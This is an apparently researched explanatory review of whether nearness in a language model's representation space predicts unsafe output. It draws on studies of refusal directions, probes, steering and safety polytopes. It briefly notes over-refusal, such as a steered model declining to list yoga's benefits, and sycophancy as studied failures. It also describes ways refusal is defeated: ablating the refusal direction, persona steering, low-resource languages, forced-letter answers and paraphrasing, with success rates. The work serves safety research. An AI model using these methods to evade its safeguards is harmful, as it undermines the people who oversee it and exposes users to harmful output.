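# Does distance to failure in representation space predict whether a language model is safe?

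## The claim and the terms it uses

Distance to failure in representation space is a proposed measure of how close a language model is to producing unsafe output. Before it writes a word, a model turns the text it has received into long lists of numbers. Each list can be treated as the coordinates of a point in representation space. A good deal of safety research, including work on detectors, defences and audits, is based on the idea that some part of this space corresponds to harmful behaviour, so that a point near that part indicates danger even when the answer is harmless.

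Suppose one user asks a chatbot outright for a fraudulent email in a bank's name, and another asks for the same email as a prop in a film script. The model refuses both. A researcher with access to the model's internals then compares the two prompts' positions in representation space with those of several thousand earlier prompts whose outcomes are on record. The film-script prompt lies near a cluster of prompts that led to harmful answers, and the outright request lies far from it. The question is whether that closeness makes the film-script prompt a near miss.

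Gao, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Shaping the Safety Boundaries*, ran 32,507 prompts through Vicuna-7B, an open chat model, and plotted their positions in the model's representation space. Harmful requests that the model refused clustered together, and prompts that had tricked it into answering fell mostly outside that cluster. But calling a refused prompt a near miss means claiming that the model would have answered with a little bad luck or slightly different wording. The plot shows only positions, so we still need to test whether a prompt's position predicts the chance of a failure that nobody has yet seen.

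People want distance to failure to predict safety because it would then give a warning before any failure. De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* that only such a warning leaves time to stop or redirect the model's answer. Aviation already treats closeness as a warning. The FAA's *ENR 1.14 Air Traffic Incidents* counts a collision hazard at less than 500 feet between aircraft as a near midair collision, and the agency investigates every report. KBIA (2025) reported that airliners and helicopters had 15,214 close-proximity events around Washington's Reagan National airport in just over three years. After the collision that killed 67 people there in January 2025, the NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) faulted the FAA for failing to act in time on such data.

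The analogy is weak in one respect, because two aircraft must pass through every smaller distance before they collide, while rewording a prompt can shift its activations from one point to another without passing through the points between.

### From text to a point

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Always picking the most probable token is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same answer to the same prompt each time. In sampling, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, so the same prompt can produce a refusal on one run and a harmful answer on another.

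A language model passes text through a stack of layers. The three models that De Negri and colleagues studied have 32 layers each. After each layer, every token has its own vector of numbers, called its activation. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) describes this vector as the token's starting vector plus everything that the blocks of each layer so far have added to it. Some of those blocks, called attention blocks, carry information forward from earlier tokens, so information about the whole prompt can collect at the last token. Researchers therefore often read the activation there.

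An activation in a mid-sized model has several thousand numbers, so representation space has several thousand axes. We can picture it with only two axes, as a sheet of graph paper on which every prompt is a dot.

If the dots for many prompts that the model refused have average coordinates (1, 2), and the dots for many prompts that drew harmful answers average (5, 5), the arrow from the first average to the second runs 4 across and 3 up, and is 5 units long. Shrinking it to length 1 gives the direction (0.8, 0.6). *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) uses this method, called a difference in means, and notes that it needs no human judgement beyond the choice of the two groups.

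Projection onto a direction measures how far along the arrow a dot lies. If the film-script prompt is at (4, 4), its projection, measured from the refused average, is (4 − 1) × 0.8 + (4 − 2) × 0.6 = 3.6, most of the way to 5. The plain request, at (1, 3), has a projection of only 0.6. Projection ignores how far a dot lies to the side of the arrow, so a dot at (1, 8) also has a projection of 3.6, even though it is 5 units from the harmful-answer average and the film-script dot is only about 1.4 units from it.

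A probe is a small classifier trained on labelled activations. Training finds weights *w* and an offset *b* such that *w·h* + *b* tends to be positive for activations *h* with one label and negative for the rest. The probe's boundary is where this sum equals zero, and an activation's margin is its signed distance from that boundary, (*w·h* + *b*)/‖*w*‖. The boundary need not be perpendicular to the line through the two groups' average activations. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) illustrates a case in which two groups overlap heavily along that line while a linear classifier still separates them fairly well.

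Steering adds a multiple of some vector to the activation while the model runs. The result is written *x* + *αd* in *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), and the remaining layers compute from it. Subtracting 3 units of the arrow from the film-script dot moves it from (4, 4) to (1.6, 2.2), level with the plain request. If the model's behaviour then changes, the direction has some causal effect on behaviour, which a probe's accuracy alone cannot establish.

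A refusal is an answer that declines the request. A jailbreak is an input designed to get an answer the model would normally refuse to give, and its attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which it gets a harmful answer. A failure is any output that a stated judge or rule counts as unsafe, so the set of failures can change with the judge. The refusal direction is the average activation on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Researchers use it both to detect refusal and to change it. Because it compares kinds of request, it can point in a different direction from the arrow in the graph-paper example, which compares kinds of response.

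### The four premises

The idea that closeness signals danger is really four claims, each of which can fail while the ones before it hold.

1. **Failures occupy a region.** At some layer and token there is a set of activations from which the model goes on to fail. Since sampling makes the outcome a matter of chance, "goes on to fail" has to mean failing with a probability above some chosen level.
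2. **Some measure of nearness to the region is meaningful.** The space comes with no ruler. Someone has to choose one, and different choices can rank the same two activations in opposite orders.
3. **Nearer activations fail more often.** If *d*(*h*) is the distance from activation *h* to the region, the probability of failure falls as *d*(*h*) grows.
4. **The link holds for new prompts, new models and deliberate pressure.** It survives inputs unlike those used to find the region, and it survives people who search for inputs that look distant and still succeed.

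On the first premise, researchers have proposed several shapes for the region. Gao and colleagues draw a closed "safety boundary" around the refused prompts. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, use a polytope, which has flat sides. *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* (2026) replaces those sides with cones and other curved surfaces. Control theory adds barrier functions, which are meant to keep a moving system from entering a forbidden region. For the second premise, *Geometry-Lite* (2026) offers three ways to measure distance: to the average of each class, to the nearest labelled examples, or by the margin of a linear probe.

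The third premise is easy to confuse with good classification. A probe could put every refused prompt on one side of its line and every answered prompt on the other, yet the margins among the refused prompts may bear no relation to how likely each was to fail. Any near misses are among the refused prompts, so even an excellent detector can be useless for telling them from safe refusals.

*How to Tame a Multi-Headed Hydra?* (2026) presents a method for steering models away from several categories of harm, with a risk score that combines these premises. For each category, the method averages the activations of safe and of unsafe examples and scales both averages to length 1, giving a safe prototype *s* and an unsafe prototype *u*. It also scales the current activation to length 1, giving *z*, and computes *z·u* − *z·s*, which grows as the activation points more towards the unsafe prototype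 than the safe one. The risk score is zero below a threshold set on held-out examples and rises linearly to one above it. The method therefore assumes that an average can represent a region, that angle can measure distance, that risk rises with closeness to the unsafe prototype, and that the held-out examples resemble what users will send. The last assumption is empirical and may not hold, and a score between zero and one is not necessarily a probability of harm.

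### Whose distance, and which risk

"The model is close to failing" can refer to at least three things: a single prompt, a conversation or a whole model. For a single prompt, the activation is read at the prompt's last token or just after the answer begins. *ForeSight* (2026), for example, aims to use the internal state after one generated token to predict whether the finished answer will be harmful. In a conversation, earlier turns and the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt) change the activation that the same request produces.

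A whole model has no single activation, so its position has to be either an average over some set of prompts or a distance between its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and those of another model. Distance between weights is a loose guide. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reasons that if a change of size ‖*u*‖ in the weights moves an activation by at most *L*‖*u*‖, then the activation's projection onto the refusal direction also moves by at most *L*‖*u*‖. The paper's experiments do not estimate *L*, and without an estimate the bound cannot guarantee that refusal survives. The bound also limits improvement as much as deterioration, so a model that stays close to an unsafe starting point stays unsafe. In *When Behavioral Safety Evaluation Fails*, Jiang, Gjølbye and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model that refused every test prompt was robustly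 safe or one small step from complying.

The risk that distance is supposed to predict also varies. The simplest kind is the risk of failure when someone samples the same prompt many times. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B without a jailbreak. With a single greedy answer per request, 1.6% of the requests drew a harmful response. With 10,000 samples per request, 74.0% drew at least one. Most of the refusals were therefore near misses, in the sense that the same request could also draw a harmful response, though sometimes very rarely. Any measure of distance can be tested on how well it ranks these requests by how likely that is.

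Rewording a request is a different risk, since it can make a harmful answer more likely even when no one is trying to trick the model. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request. For the question "What is the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes?", they estimated the chance of a harmful answer from the model Phi-4 at about one in a million for the original wording and 0.19 for the worst paraphrase. A distance that correctly placed the original wording as very safe would have been a poor guide to the risk from a user who phrased the question differently.

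The other two risks are failure under attack, when someone searches for a jailbreak, and failure after fine-tuning, when further training changes the model itself. Three things measured and four risks make twelve pairings. Evidence for one pairing is not evidence for another, because the risks often do not rise and fall together.

Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, tested four models that refused all 100 of their harmful requests under greedy decoding. They then followed the most probable continuations of each answer, at most two per token for eight tokens, used another model to judge which had turned harmful, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones. On the plain requests, the result was 0.211 for Mistral-7B, about fifty times the 0.004 for each of two Qwen2.5 models. With the most harmful of 18 standard jailbreak templates, the order reversed,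 and the Qwen models scored about 0.91 to Mistral's 0.78. Eight tokens cover only the opening of an answer, and the exact figures depend on the judge. Still, a distance that ranked these models correctly for plain requests would have ranked them wrongly for the templates.

Conversations show the same split. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, gave seven models system prompts that assigned them personalities unrelated to safety. Plain harmful requests never succeeded under any personality, but jailbreak success varied widely. A system prompt calling for conscientiousness raised the success rate of one fixed set of jailbreaks on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%, while the most resistant personality lowered the success rate of another fixed set on Llama-3.1-8B from 54% to 2%. A test of a distance measure that used only plain requests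 would therefore have had no failures to predict.

With fine-tuning, the same distance can help predict one risk and be nearly useless for predicting another. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how far each of several hundred prompts lay from the centre of a harmful training set, using the model as it was before that training. After the training, prompts nearer the centre drew more malicious answers. The rank correlation between distance and malice averaged −0.73 over twelve combinations of model and dataset (−1 is a perfect inverse ranking, 0 no relation). Before the training, the correlation was only −0.07, presumably because the models gave few malicious answers to rank. A researcher who saw only the −0.07 would have discarded the measure, but might have trusted it to flag dangerous prompts in a model without fine-tuning after seeing only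 the −0.73.

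## Whether unsafe behaviour occupies a region

Research on whether unsafe behaviour occupies a region of representation space mostly starts with refusal, because refusals are easy to recognise and a model that refuses a harmful request has not failed on it. If refusal occupies a fixed region, failure might begin at its boundary.

### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed a refusal direction for each of 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. At a given layer and token position, the direction is

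*r* = (1/*n*) Σ *h*(harmful request) − (1/*m*) Σ *h*(harmless request),

where *h* is the activation and each sum runs over one set of requests. They used 128 requests of each kind. They read the activations at the template tokens, which a chat system inserts between the end of the user's message and the start of the answer. This gave one candidate vector for every combination of layer and position. They kept the candidate that did most to stop refusals when they removed it and to cause refusals when they added it, provided that it changed the model's other behaviour little.

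For the removal test, Arditi and colleagues set the component of every activation along the direction to zero. The models had refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests, but now they refused far fewer and often gave answers that a separate classifier judged unsafe. For the opposite test, the researchers added the vector at one layer while the models processed 100 harmless requests, and the models began to refuse those. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous.

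### What a direction leaves open

A direction has no boundary, but a threshold *c* on the projection onto *r* divides the space into two half-spaces. Refusals should be rare in the half-space where the projection is below *c*. However, that half-space cannot be the failure region, because harmless requests, such as a request for a soup recipe, also have low projections.

Distinguishing the soup recipe from a successful jailbreak takes at least one more coordinate, for whether the request is harmful. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao et al., 2025) reports that harmfulness is best read at the end of the request, and refusal at the end of the template tokens that follow. So a model can represent a request as harmful and still answer it. We could then define the failure region roughly as the corner where harmfulness is high and refusal is low, though this would leave out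 any harmful request that the model represents as harmless.

An experiment that controls a behaviour also does not show which activations the behaviour occurs at. The removal experiment may produce activations that ordinary prompts never produce. Arditi and colleagues chose their vector for its effect on refusal and did not require a prompt's position along it to predict anything.

The paper's own results include a case where position along the direction does not determine the outcome. After the direction is removed, every activation has the same projection onto it, zero. Llama-2 7B then gave harmful answers to 79.9% of 159 harmful requests when it had no system prompt, but to only 22.6% with its default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. For Llama-2 70B the figures were 62.9% and 4.4%. Qwen 7B hardly changed, at 74.8% and 79.2%. Whatever still reduced harmful answers from the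 Llama models must lie along other directions.

### Several directions, and a persona

Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) looked for those other directions in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, which describes refusal as controlled by cones. A cone is the set of all positive mixtures of a few basic directions. If they are right, a prompt can move a long way towards or away from refusal with little change in its projection onto any single vector. But a cone is still a set of ways to change behaviour, so it doesn't show which positions lead to failure.

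Steering a model along a direction that has little to do with refusal can also change whether it refuses. Zhong and Li (2026), in *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, computed a direction for a compliant persona by contrasting system prompts written to elicit compliance with prompts written to elicit the reverse. When they steered Llama-3.1-8B along this direction, the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts fell from 97.4% to 1.6%. Most of the steered outputs (56.2%) were incoherent or otherwise degenerate, and 42.2% complied with the request.

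The cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18, where −1 would mean exactly opposite and 0 perpendicular. Zhong and Li conclude that the persona vector does not simply cancel the refusal vector. This conclusion may be too strong, because they added the persona vector at three times a reference length. At that size, it lowers the projection onto the refusal direction by 0.54 of the reference length.

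Zhong and Li's better evidence comes from trying to restore refusals. With the persona still in place, adding the refusal vector at layer 14 left refusals at 2.6%. Adding it at layer 22 raised them to 42.8%, and adding it at layers 22 and 24 raised them to 65.5%. Removing the persona component at layer 22 restored refusals to 85.9%, whereas removing a random component there left them at 1.6%. Removing the persona component at layer 20 restored them to 96.8%, but Zhong and Li had added the persona vector at that layer, so this mostly undid their own intervention. Qwen2.5-7B showed a weaker version of the pattern, with refusals falling from 69.0% to 31.9% under the persona.

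The layer 14 result matters most for premise 1. Those activations had a large refusal component, but the model almost never refused. A threshold on the refusal projection at that layer would have classified them all as safe.

### Other languages

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, translated the English requests used to compute the refusal direction into 13 more languages. Removing the direction computed from English raised compliance with harmful requests in every language they tried. Removing directions computed from German, Chinese or Thai did the same, and brought compliance close to 90% or higher in the languages where the models normally refuse. This is good evidence that the refusal direction is a property of the model rather than an accident of the English requests.

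The positions of the requests along that direction varied much more between languages. Without intervention, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.9% of the harmful requests in English, 29.2% in Korean and 82.9% in Yoruba. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to poor separation outside English, where harmful and harmless requests often lie close together. The boundary between them can therefore differ even when languages share a direction, and a threshold fitted to English requests could misclassify many of the Korean ones.

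Yoruba was the only clearly low-resource language in that study, meaning one with little text or software for training models. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Qwen2.5-14B on three more: Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Before any intervention, the model complied with 24.7% of harmful requests in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Removing the Belarusian direction raised compliance with English requests from 4.9% to 93%, almost as much as removing the English direction did. Removing the Bashkir direction left English compliance at 6%, and removing the Tajik direction raised it only to 33%. Removing the Bashkir or Tajik direction also didn't increase compliance in its own language, although there was little room for an increase.

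The likely reason is that the difference-of-means formula always returns a vector, even when the two groups of requests don't differ in the way the researcher intends. If a model answers both harmful and harmless requests in Bashkir, the difference between their averages contains little about refusal. When Ivanova added the English direction, compliance fell from 88% to 41%, so the model could still refuse in Bashkir, but Bashkir requests did little to trigger refusal on their own. These results come from one model and machine translations, which Ivanova checked by hand with help from related languages.

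### Answers that must be a letter

Changing a question's format can also remove refusal. In *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a benchmark of hazardous questions about biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. They asked each question both in open-ended form and with four options and an instruction to answer with a letter. The model almost always picked a letter, even on questions that it refused in most of ten open-ended runs.

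Here the activation's position changed with the model's behaviour. The model usually refused certain questions when they were open-ended, and for these the cosine between the activation and the refusal direction was 0.11 to 0.12 at layer 11. When the same questions were multiple-choice, the cosine was 0.035 to 0.038, close to the 0.03 for harmless control questions. Among the open-ended questions, the cosine was also higher for those the model refused more often, and a distance measure requires this kind of graded relation. Epifantsev and colleagues computed their direction from prompts that the model had refused and prompts that it had answered, so it reflects outcomes more directly than a direction computed by contrasting kinds of request. In a second model, Qwen3-8B, the difference between the two formats had the same sign but was small and noisy.

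To test the cause, they switched off the ten attention heads (parts of attention blocks) that most favoured the answer letters. The probability of a token that typically opens a refusal rose from under 0.01 to about 0.05, while switching off random heads in the same layers had little effect. So the instruction to pick a letter probably competes with refusal, though the increase was small. As with the soup recipe, a hazardous question that the model answers had almost the same cosine as an ordinary harmless question, so this coordinate alone cannot mark out a failure region. Whether an answer consisting only of a letter counts as a failure also depends on the judge.

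### The safety polytope

Other researchers have tried to draw the boundary explicitly, but a classifier will produce a boundary for almost any set of labels. In a space with 4,096 axes, a flat boundary can separate up to 4,097 points in general position however we label them, so a perfect fit to the training examples is no evidence of a region. High accuracy on held-out examples shows that activations contain information about the label, but the label may describe the topic of a text, whereas premise 1 concerns what the model goes on to do.

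The polytope of Chen and colleagues consists of *K* inequalities,

*φₖ·f* ≤ *ξₖ* for every *k* from 1 to *K*,

where each inequality allows one half-space and an activation counts as safe only if it satisfies them all. The vector *f* is not the activation itself. A small trained layer, the concept encoder, computes it from the activation, so sides that are flat in the encoder's space can bend in the model's own.

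Training adjusts the encoder, the directions *φₖ* and the thresholds *ξₖ* together. It penalises a safe example for every inequality the example breaks or nearly breaks. It assigns each unsafe example to one side, or facet, of the polytope and penalises the example unless it lies clearly beyond that facet. The labels can come from people's judgements of a text's content or from whether an attack succeeded. Only labels based on attack success record failure in the sense of premise 1.

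Chen and colleagues motivate the shape with a theorem about safe policies (rules for choosing actions). If several policies are safe, any policy whose average features are a mixture of theirs is also safe, and these mixtures form a region with flat sides. But the theorem concerns averages over whole courses of action, so it doesn't guarantee that a single activation halfway between two safe ones is safe.

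The polytope was a less accurate classifier than a plain neural network of equal size, with held-out accuracies of 91.2% against 97.3% on Llama-2 7B and 84.0% against 87.6% on Qwen2-1.5B. On a separate collection of texts that annotators had sorted into 14 categories of harm, a single facet, which is one flat boundary, reached 76.8% accuracy for Ministral-8B. Using 40 facets raised this only to 82.5%, and many of them stayed inactive during training.

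Two results suggest that the polytope nevertheless captured something in the models. With the concept encoder, individual facets came to respond to particular kinds of harm, such as kidnapping or bullying, though the training labels said only safe or unsafe. When the researchers moved activations back inside the polytope during generation, average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0.3% on Llama-2 7B and from 55.8% to 3.3% on Ministral-8B. The plain network protected the models less well when used in the same way, despite its higher accuracy. This test of behaviour counts for more than accuracy does, but it has two weaknesses. The training data included strings from three of the nine attacks, and Ministral-8B often produced incoherent text under attack, which lowers the attack success rate without showing that the activation has reached a safe region.

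### Two planes, or a cone

*Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification* revisits how many planes are needed to bound the region. The method trains a separate classifier for each of the 14 harm categories, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that re-expresses each activation as a long list of features, most of them zero. On Qwen3.5-9B, the preferred number of planes was two for 12 of the 14 categories, with accuracy of about 95% to 99%. An earlier, smaller model had needed between 5 and 25 planes without the autoencoder.

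The procedure could hardly have chosen fewer than two planes. It groups the unsafe examples into clusters, picks the number of clusters with the best silhouette score (a measure of how well separated clusters are), and starts with one plane per cluster. Because a silhouette score requires at least two clusters, the result is about as consistent with one plane as with two. The autoencoder also keeps training while the planes are being fitted, so the labels help shape the space in which the two-plane boundary looks simple.

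The shape of the region is as uncertain as the number of planes. With 36 constraints covering all the categories at once, cones reached 95.6% accuracy, cylinders 95.0% and flat planes 94.0%. The paper attributes the planes' lower accuracy to differences in scale between them. Of the 36 cylinders, 27 shrank to a radius of zero, and 9 of the 36 cones widened until they were flat. If such different shapes fit almost equally well, the accuracy of any one shape is weak evidence that the model's own boundary has that shape.

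Results from the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, which has not had instruction training, are more informative. Two planes were also the preferred number for 12 categories in this model, with accuracies from 81% to 99%. A base model has not been trained to refuse, so these planes cannot mark the boundary of refusal. They separate text about harmful subjects from other text. The classifier did find a real feature of the model's representations, but a model can represent a subject accurately whether or not it will go on to give a harmful answer.

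In a test on 482 prompts, adding the polytope to Qwen2-1.5B raised the share of harmful prompts blocked from 82.4% to 84.1%, but lowered the share of helpful prompts allowed through from 96.5% to 89.3%.

### A boundary around refusals

The safety boundary of Gao and colleagues encloses harmful requests that the model refuses, whereas the polytope encloses safe examples. Jailbreaks and ordinary harmless requests both lie outside the safety boundary. When a request crosses the boundary outwards, the model no longer refuses it, which is dangerous only if the request is harmful.

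Gao and colleagues argue that the region must be closed, because harmful and harmless requests overlap in most layers and no flat boundary divides them. Their evidence is maps that reduce thousands of dimensions to a few. Overlap on such a map does not rule out separation in the full space, because the requests may differ in ways the map does not preserve.

They also tested the boundary by pushing activations in random directions. With no push, Vicuna-7B resisted more than 99% of the harmful requests. The rate fell as the push grew, with a steep drop over a narrow range, for example between 10 and 20 units at the first layer. A closed region would produce such a drop, since a long enough push in any direction leads out of it. But general damage to the model's processing would also produce one, and we cannot distinguish the two explanations from the resistance rate alone.

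Gao and colleagues then built a defence on the idea. It replaces each coordinate *x* of an activation with

*x′* = *α* tanh(*β*(*x* − *μ*)) + *μ*,

where *μ* is an average computed from 400 harmful requests. The function tanh levels off at −1 and 1, so *x′* can never be more than *α* from *μ*. The boundary in use is thus a box around an average. The researchers did not read the size of the box off the model. They had a search procedure choose *α*, *β* and the layers to treat, so as to resist one type of attack while changing few layers.

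Before the defence, fewer than 40% of the jailbreak activations lay within the region of the harmful requests, and afterwards all of them did. On Llama-2, the defence stopped between 92% and 100% of attacks of each of four types. On Vicuna-7B, the model that the researchers had mapped, it stopped every attack of one type but only 44%, 58% and 76% of the others. If the prompts in these attacks had also moved inside the region, many of them still drew harmful answers from there. The measured region may well have been a poor approximation of the true one, but in that case finding every jailbreak inside it is not evidence for the true boundary either.

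### One region or many

Different kinds of failure could each have their own region or share one. Shah, Angeline and colleagues (*Death by a Thousand Directions*, 2025) trained 55 probes on Llama-3.1-8B, each for a different kind of harm, such as employment scams or racial hatred. The probe directions were nearly parallel. In all but one layer, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of their combined squared length.

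The appearance of one region for all harm may come from how the probes were trained. Each probe was trained to distinguish one kind of harm from harmless prompts, and the harmless prompts all came from the same dataset. Anything that sets that dataset apart, including its style, would push all 55 directions the same way. The probes' accuracy fell from 0.90 on held-out prompts to 0.65 on new datasets, which is consistent with this explanation. The highest-scoring words also included ordinary ones such as "say", "top" and "website".

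Each probe's direction also held only part of the information. When Shah and colleagues removed that direction from the activations and trained a new probe on what was left, the new probe was also highly accurate. Removing all 55 directions from the running model raised the share of safe responses to 100 harmful prompts only from 89% to 91%. Steering along the shared direction had a much larger effect, cutting the success rate of one attack from 94% to 50%. The shared direction could therefore influence the model, but the model did not depend on it to produce or withhold harmful answers.

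Kakkar, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared something else in *HarmThoughts* and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They split 1,018 harmful reasoning traces, the working that some models write out before answering, into 56,931 sentences. They labelled each sentence with one of 16 roles, such as overriding a refusal, breaking a harmful task into steps or hiding the evidence. Several pairs of roles they examined had nearly perpendicular directions, which they take as a sign that the model represents the roles separately. This is weak evidence, because almost any two random directions are nearly perpendicular in a space with thousands of axes.

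Their classification results are more informative. Linear probes scored above 0.85 at telling harmful sentences from safe ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and every label counts equally. When the probes had to choose among all 16 labels, they scored between 0.46 and 0.50. The correct label was among their top five guesses about 97% of the time, so the activations contain information about roles. But the roles overlap far too much to form 16 separate regions.

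Some of the overlap probably comes from the labels. A sentence such as "this activity is illegal" counts as caution if the model then refuses and as an empty disclaimer if it then complies. A language model assigned most of the labels after reading the whole trace. A region of activations can match such labels only if the activations already reflect how the trace will end.

### Regions defined by behaviour

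The most direct way to look for a region is to record the model's activations when the behaviour occurs. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, did this in 23 models for two failures, getting stuck in repetition and sycophancy (conforming to the user's stated views). They define an empirical behavioural manifold as the set of internal states that the model occupies when it shows the behaviour. In practice, this is the area where such states are dense.

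The procedure still uses labels. A classifier first picks out the internal units whose activity best predicts the behaviour (20 to 61 for repetition, 42 to 101 for sycophancy), and the researchers then describe the region within those units. But the labels record what the output did, and the study includes checks that most of the region models lack. Changing the activations along the repetition region raised the rate of repetition in all 23 models. The main sycophancy coordinate also correlated at 0.94 on average between pairs of models, compared with 0.37 for random units. A boundary that came only from the labels would be unlikely to pass both checks, so there is a fair case that the researchers found a structure in the models for these two behaviours.

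Further training moves the regions. In Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning on example answers rotated them by 25 degrees on average, and training on preferences between answers rotated them by about 8 degrees. A region mapped before fine-tuning may therefore be out of date.

A manifold of this kind also contains the activations that are common when the behaviour occurs, whereas premise 1 requires activations from which the behaviour is likely to follow. The two can differ greatly when failures are rare. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is a failure, and a region contains the activations from 90% of failures and 5% of other answers. An activation inside the region then has less than a 2% chance of belonging to a failure. The researchers also recorded the activations while the behaviour was under way. A model that is already repeating itself may well be in a recognisable state, but that does not show it was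 in one just before the repetition began.

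## What "near" means in activation space

If failures occupy a region, the next problem is premise 2: how to measure how far an activation lies from it.

### Five measures

The table lists five ways to measure how near an activation *h* is to failure. In the formulas, *k* is a reference point, such as the average activation of prompts that drew harmful answers, and *r* is a direction. The symbols *μ* and *C* are the mean and covariance of a reference set of activations, and *δ* is a change to *h*.

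| Measure | Formula | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | √Σ(*hᵢ* − *kᵢ*)² | How much each axis affects the output, and how much activations usually vary along it |
| Cosine distance | 1 − *h·k*/(‖*h*‖‖*k*‖) | The lengths of both vectors |
| Mahalanobis distance | √((*h* − *μ*)ᵀ*C*⁻¹(*h* − *μ*)) | How much each direction affects the output |
| Projection onto *r* | (*h* − *k*)·*r*/‖*r*‖ | Any difference perpendicular to *r* |
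| Smallest change that alters behaviour | the least ‖*δ*‖ for which *h* + *δ* leads to failure | Whether any prompt could produce *h* + *δ* |

Euclidean distance is the length of the straight line between two points, and cosine distance depends only on the angle between them as seen from the origin. In the graph-paper example, the average of the harmful answers was at (5, 5). A dot at (6, 3) is 2.2 units from that average and a dot at (2, 2) is 4.2 units away, so (6, 3) is nearer by Euclidean distance. But (2, 2) is nearer by cosine distance. It lies in the same direction from the origin as (5, 5), so its cosine distance is 0, compared with 0.05 for (6, 3). Subtracting the average activation from every point changes cosine distances but not Euclidean distances.

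Mahalanobis distance adjusts for how much the reference activations vary. A gap of five units counts for more along an axis where they commonly vary by one unit than along an axis where they vary by ten. The distance measures how unusual an activation is, but an unusual activation can be harmless. Calculating it requires the inverse of the covariance matrix. With 4,096 axes, that inverse doesn't exist unless the reference set contains at least 4,097 activations, so researchers with fewer have to simplify the matrix.

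An activation can have a nonzero projection onto a feature's direction even when the feature is absent. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector used to read it. Suppose a model represents refusal by (1, 0) and an unrelated topic by (0.6, 0.8). A prompt that is about the topic but has no tendency towards refusal lies at (0.6, 0.8), and its projection onto the refusal direction is 0.6. Reading refusal correctly requires a different vector, (1, −0.75), whose dot product is 1 with the refusal vector and 0 with the topic vector.

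The smallest change that alters behaviour, *δ*, is the only one of the five measures defined by what the model does. If the boundary of failure is flat, its length equals the size of the margin. Measuring that length still requires choosing a norm, usually the Euclidean norm.

### The same behaviour at different distances

A model's behaviour does not determine the distances between its activations. Suppose a layer produces a safe activation at (0, 2) and an unsafe one at (3, 0). The next layer computes 2*x* + *y*, which gives 2 for the safe activation and 6 for the unsafe one. The safe activation is nearer to the origin, at a distance of 2 units compared with 3.

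Shrinking the first axis tenfold moves the unsafe point to (0.3, 0). If we also multiply the next layer's first weight by ten, so that it computes 20*x* + *y*, the outputs are still 2 and 6. The model behaves identically on every input, but the unsafe point is now 0.3 units from the origin, while the safe point is still 2 units away.

The same trick works with any invertible matrix *A*. If every activation *h* becomes *Ah* and the next layer's weights *W* become *WA*⁻¹, the product *Wh* does not change. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) shows that this freedom exists at a model's output. The probability of each token depends on the dot product of the final activation *λ* with that token's unembedding vector *γ*. Replacing *γ* by *Aγ* and *λ* by (*A*ᵀ)⁻¹*λ* leaves every dot product unchanged. The training objective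 depends on these vectors only through the probabilities, so it does not single out one way of measuring distance.

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (Yao, Li and Liu, 2026) sorts common quantities by which changes of coordinates preserve them. Rotations and shifts preserve Euclidean distances, angles between directions, and the order of each point's nearest neighbours. A uniform change of scale preserves the angles and the order, but not the distances. Stretching a single axis preserves none of the three, only facts such as whether several points lie on one line.

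The shrinking can also reverse the order of projections onto a difference in means, *r*. With *r* = (1, 1), the unsafe point in the example projects further than the safe one, 2.1 against 1.4. After the shrinking, *r* becomes (0.1, 1) and the safe point projects further, 2.0 against 0.03.

Stretching the coordinates affects a probe less. If the probe's weights change to match the new coordinates, its score *w·h* + *b* stays the same for every activation. The margin is that score divided by ‖*w*‖. Although ‖*w*‖ changes, it is the same for every prompt, so the ranking of prompts by margin stays the same. But the margin's absolute size is no longer meaningful, so margins can't be compared between probes. A probe retrained in the new coordinates could also rank prompts differently, because training usually penalises large weights and the stretching changes which weights are large.

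Mahalanobis distance doesn't change as long as the researcher recomputes *μ* and *C* from the same activations. Both come from the reference set, so a different set of prompts gives different distances.

### What a real transformer allows

The example is incomplete because it treats the activation as the input to only one layer. In a transformer, the activation is a running total called the residual stream, and every later block normalises it before using it. Models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 use RMSNorm, which divides the vector by its root mean square and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain.

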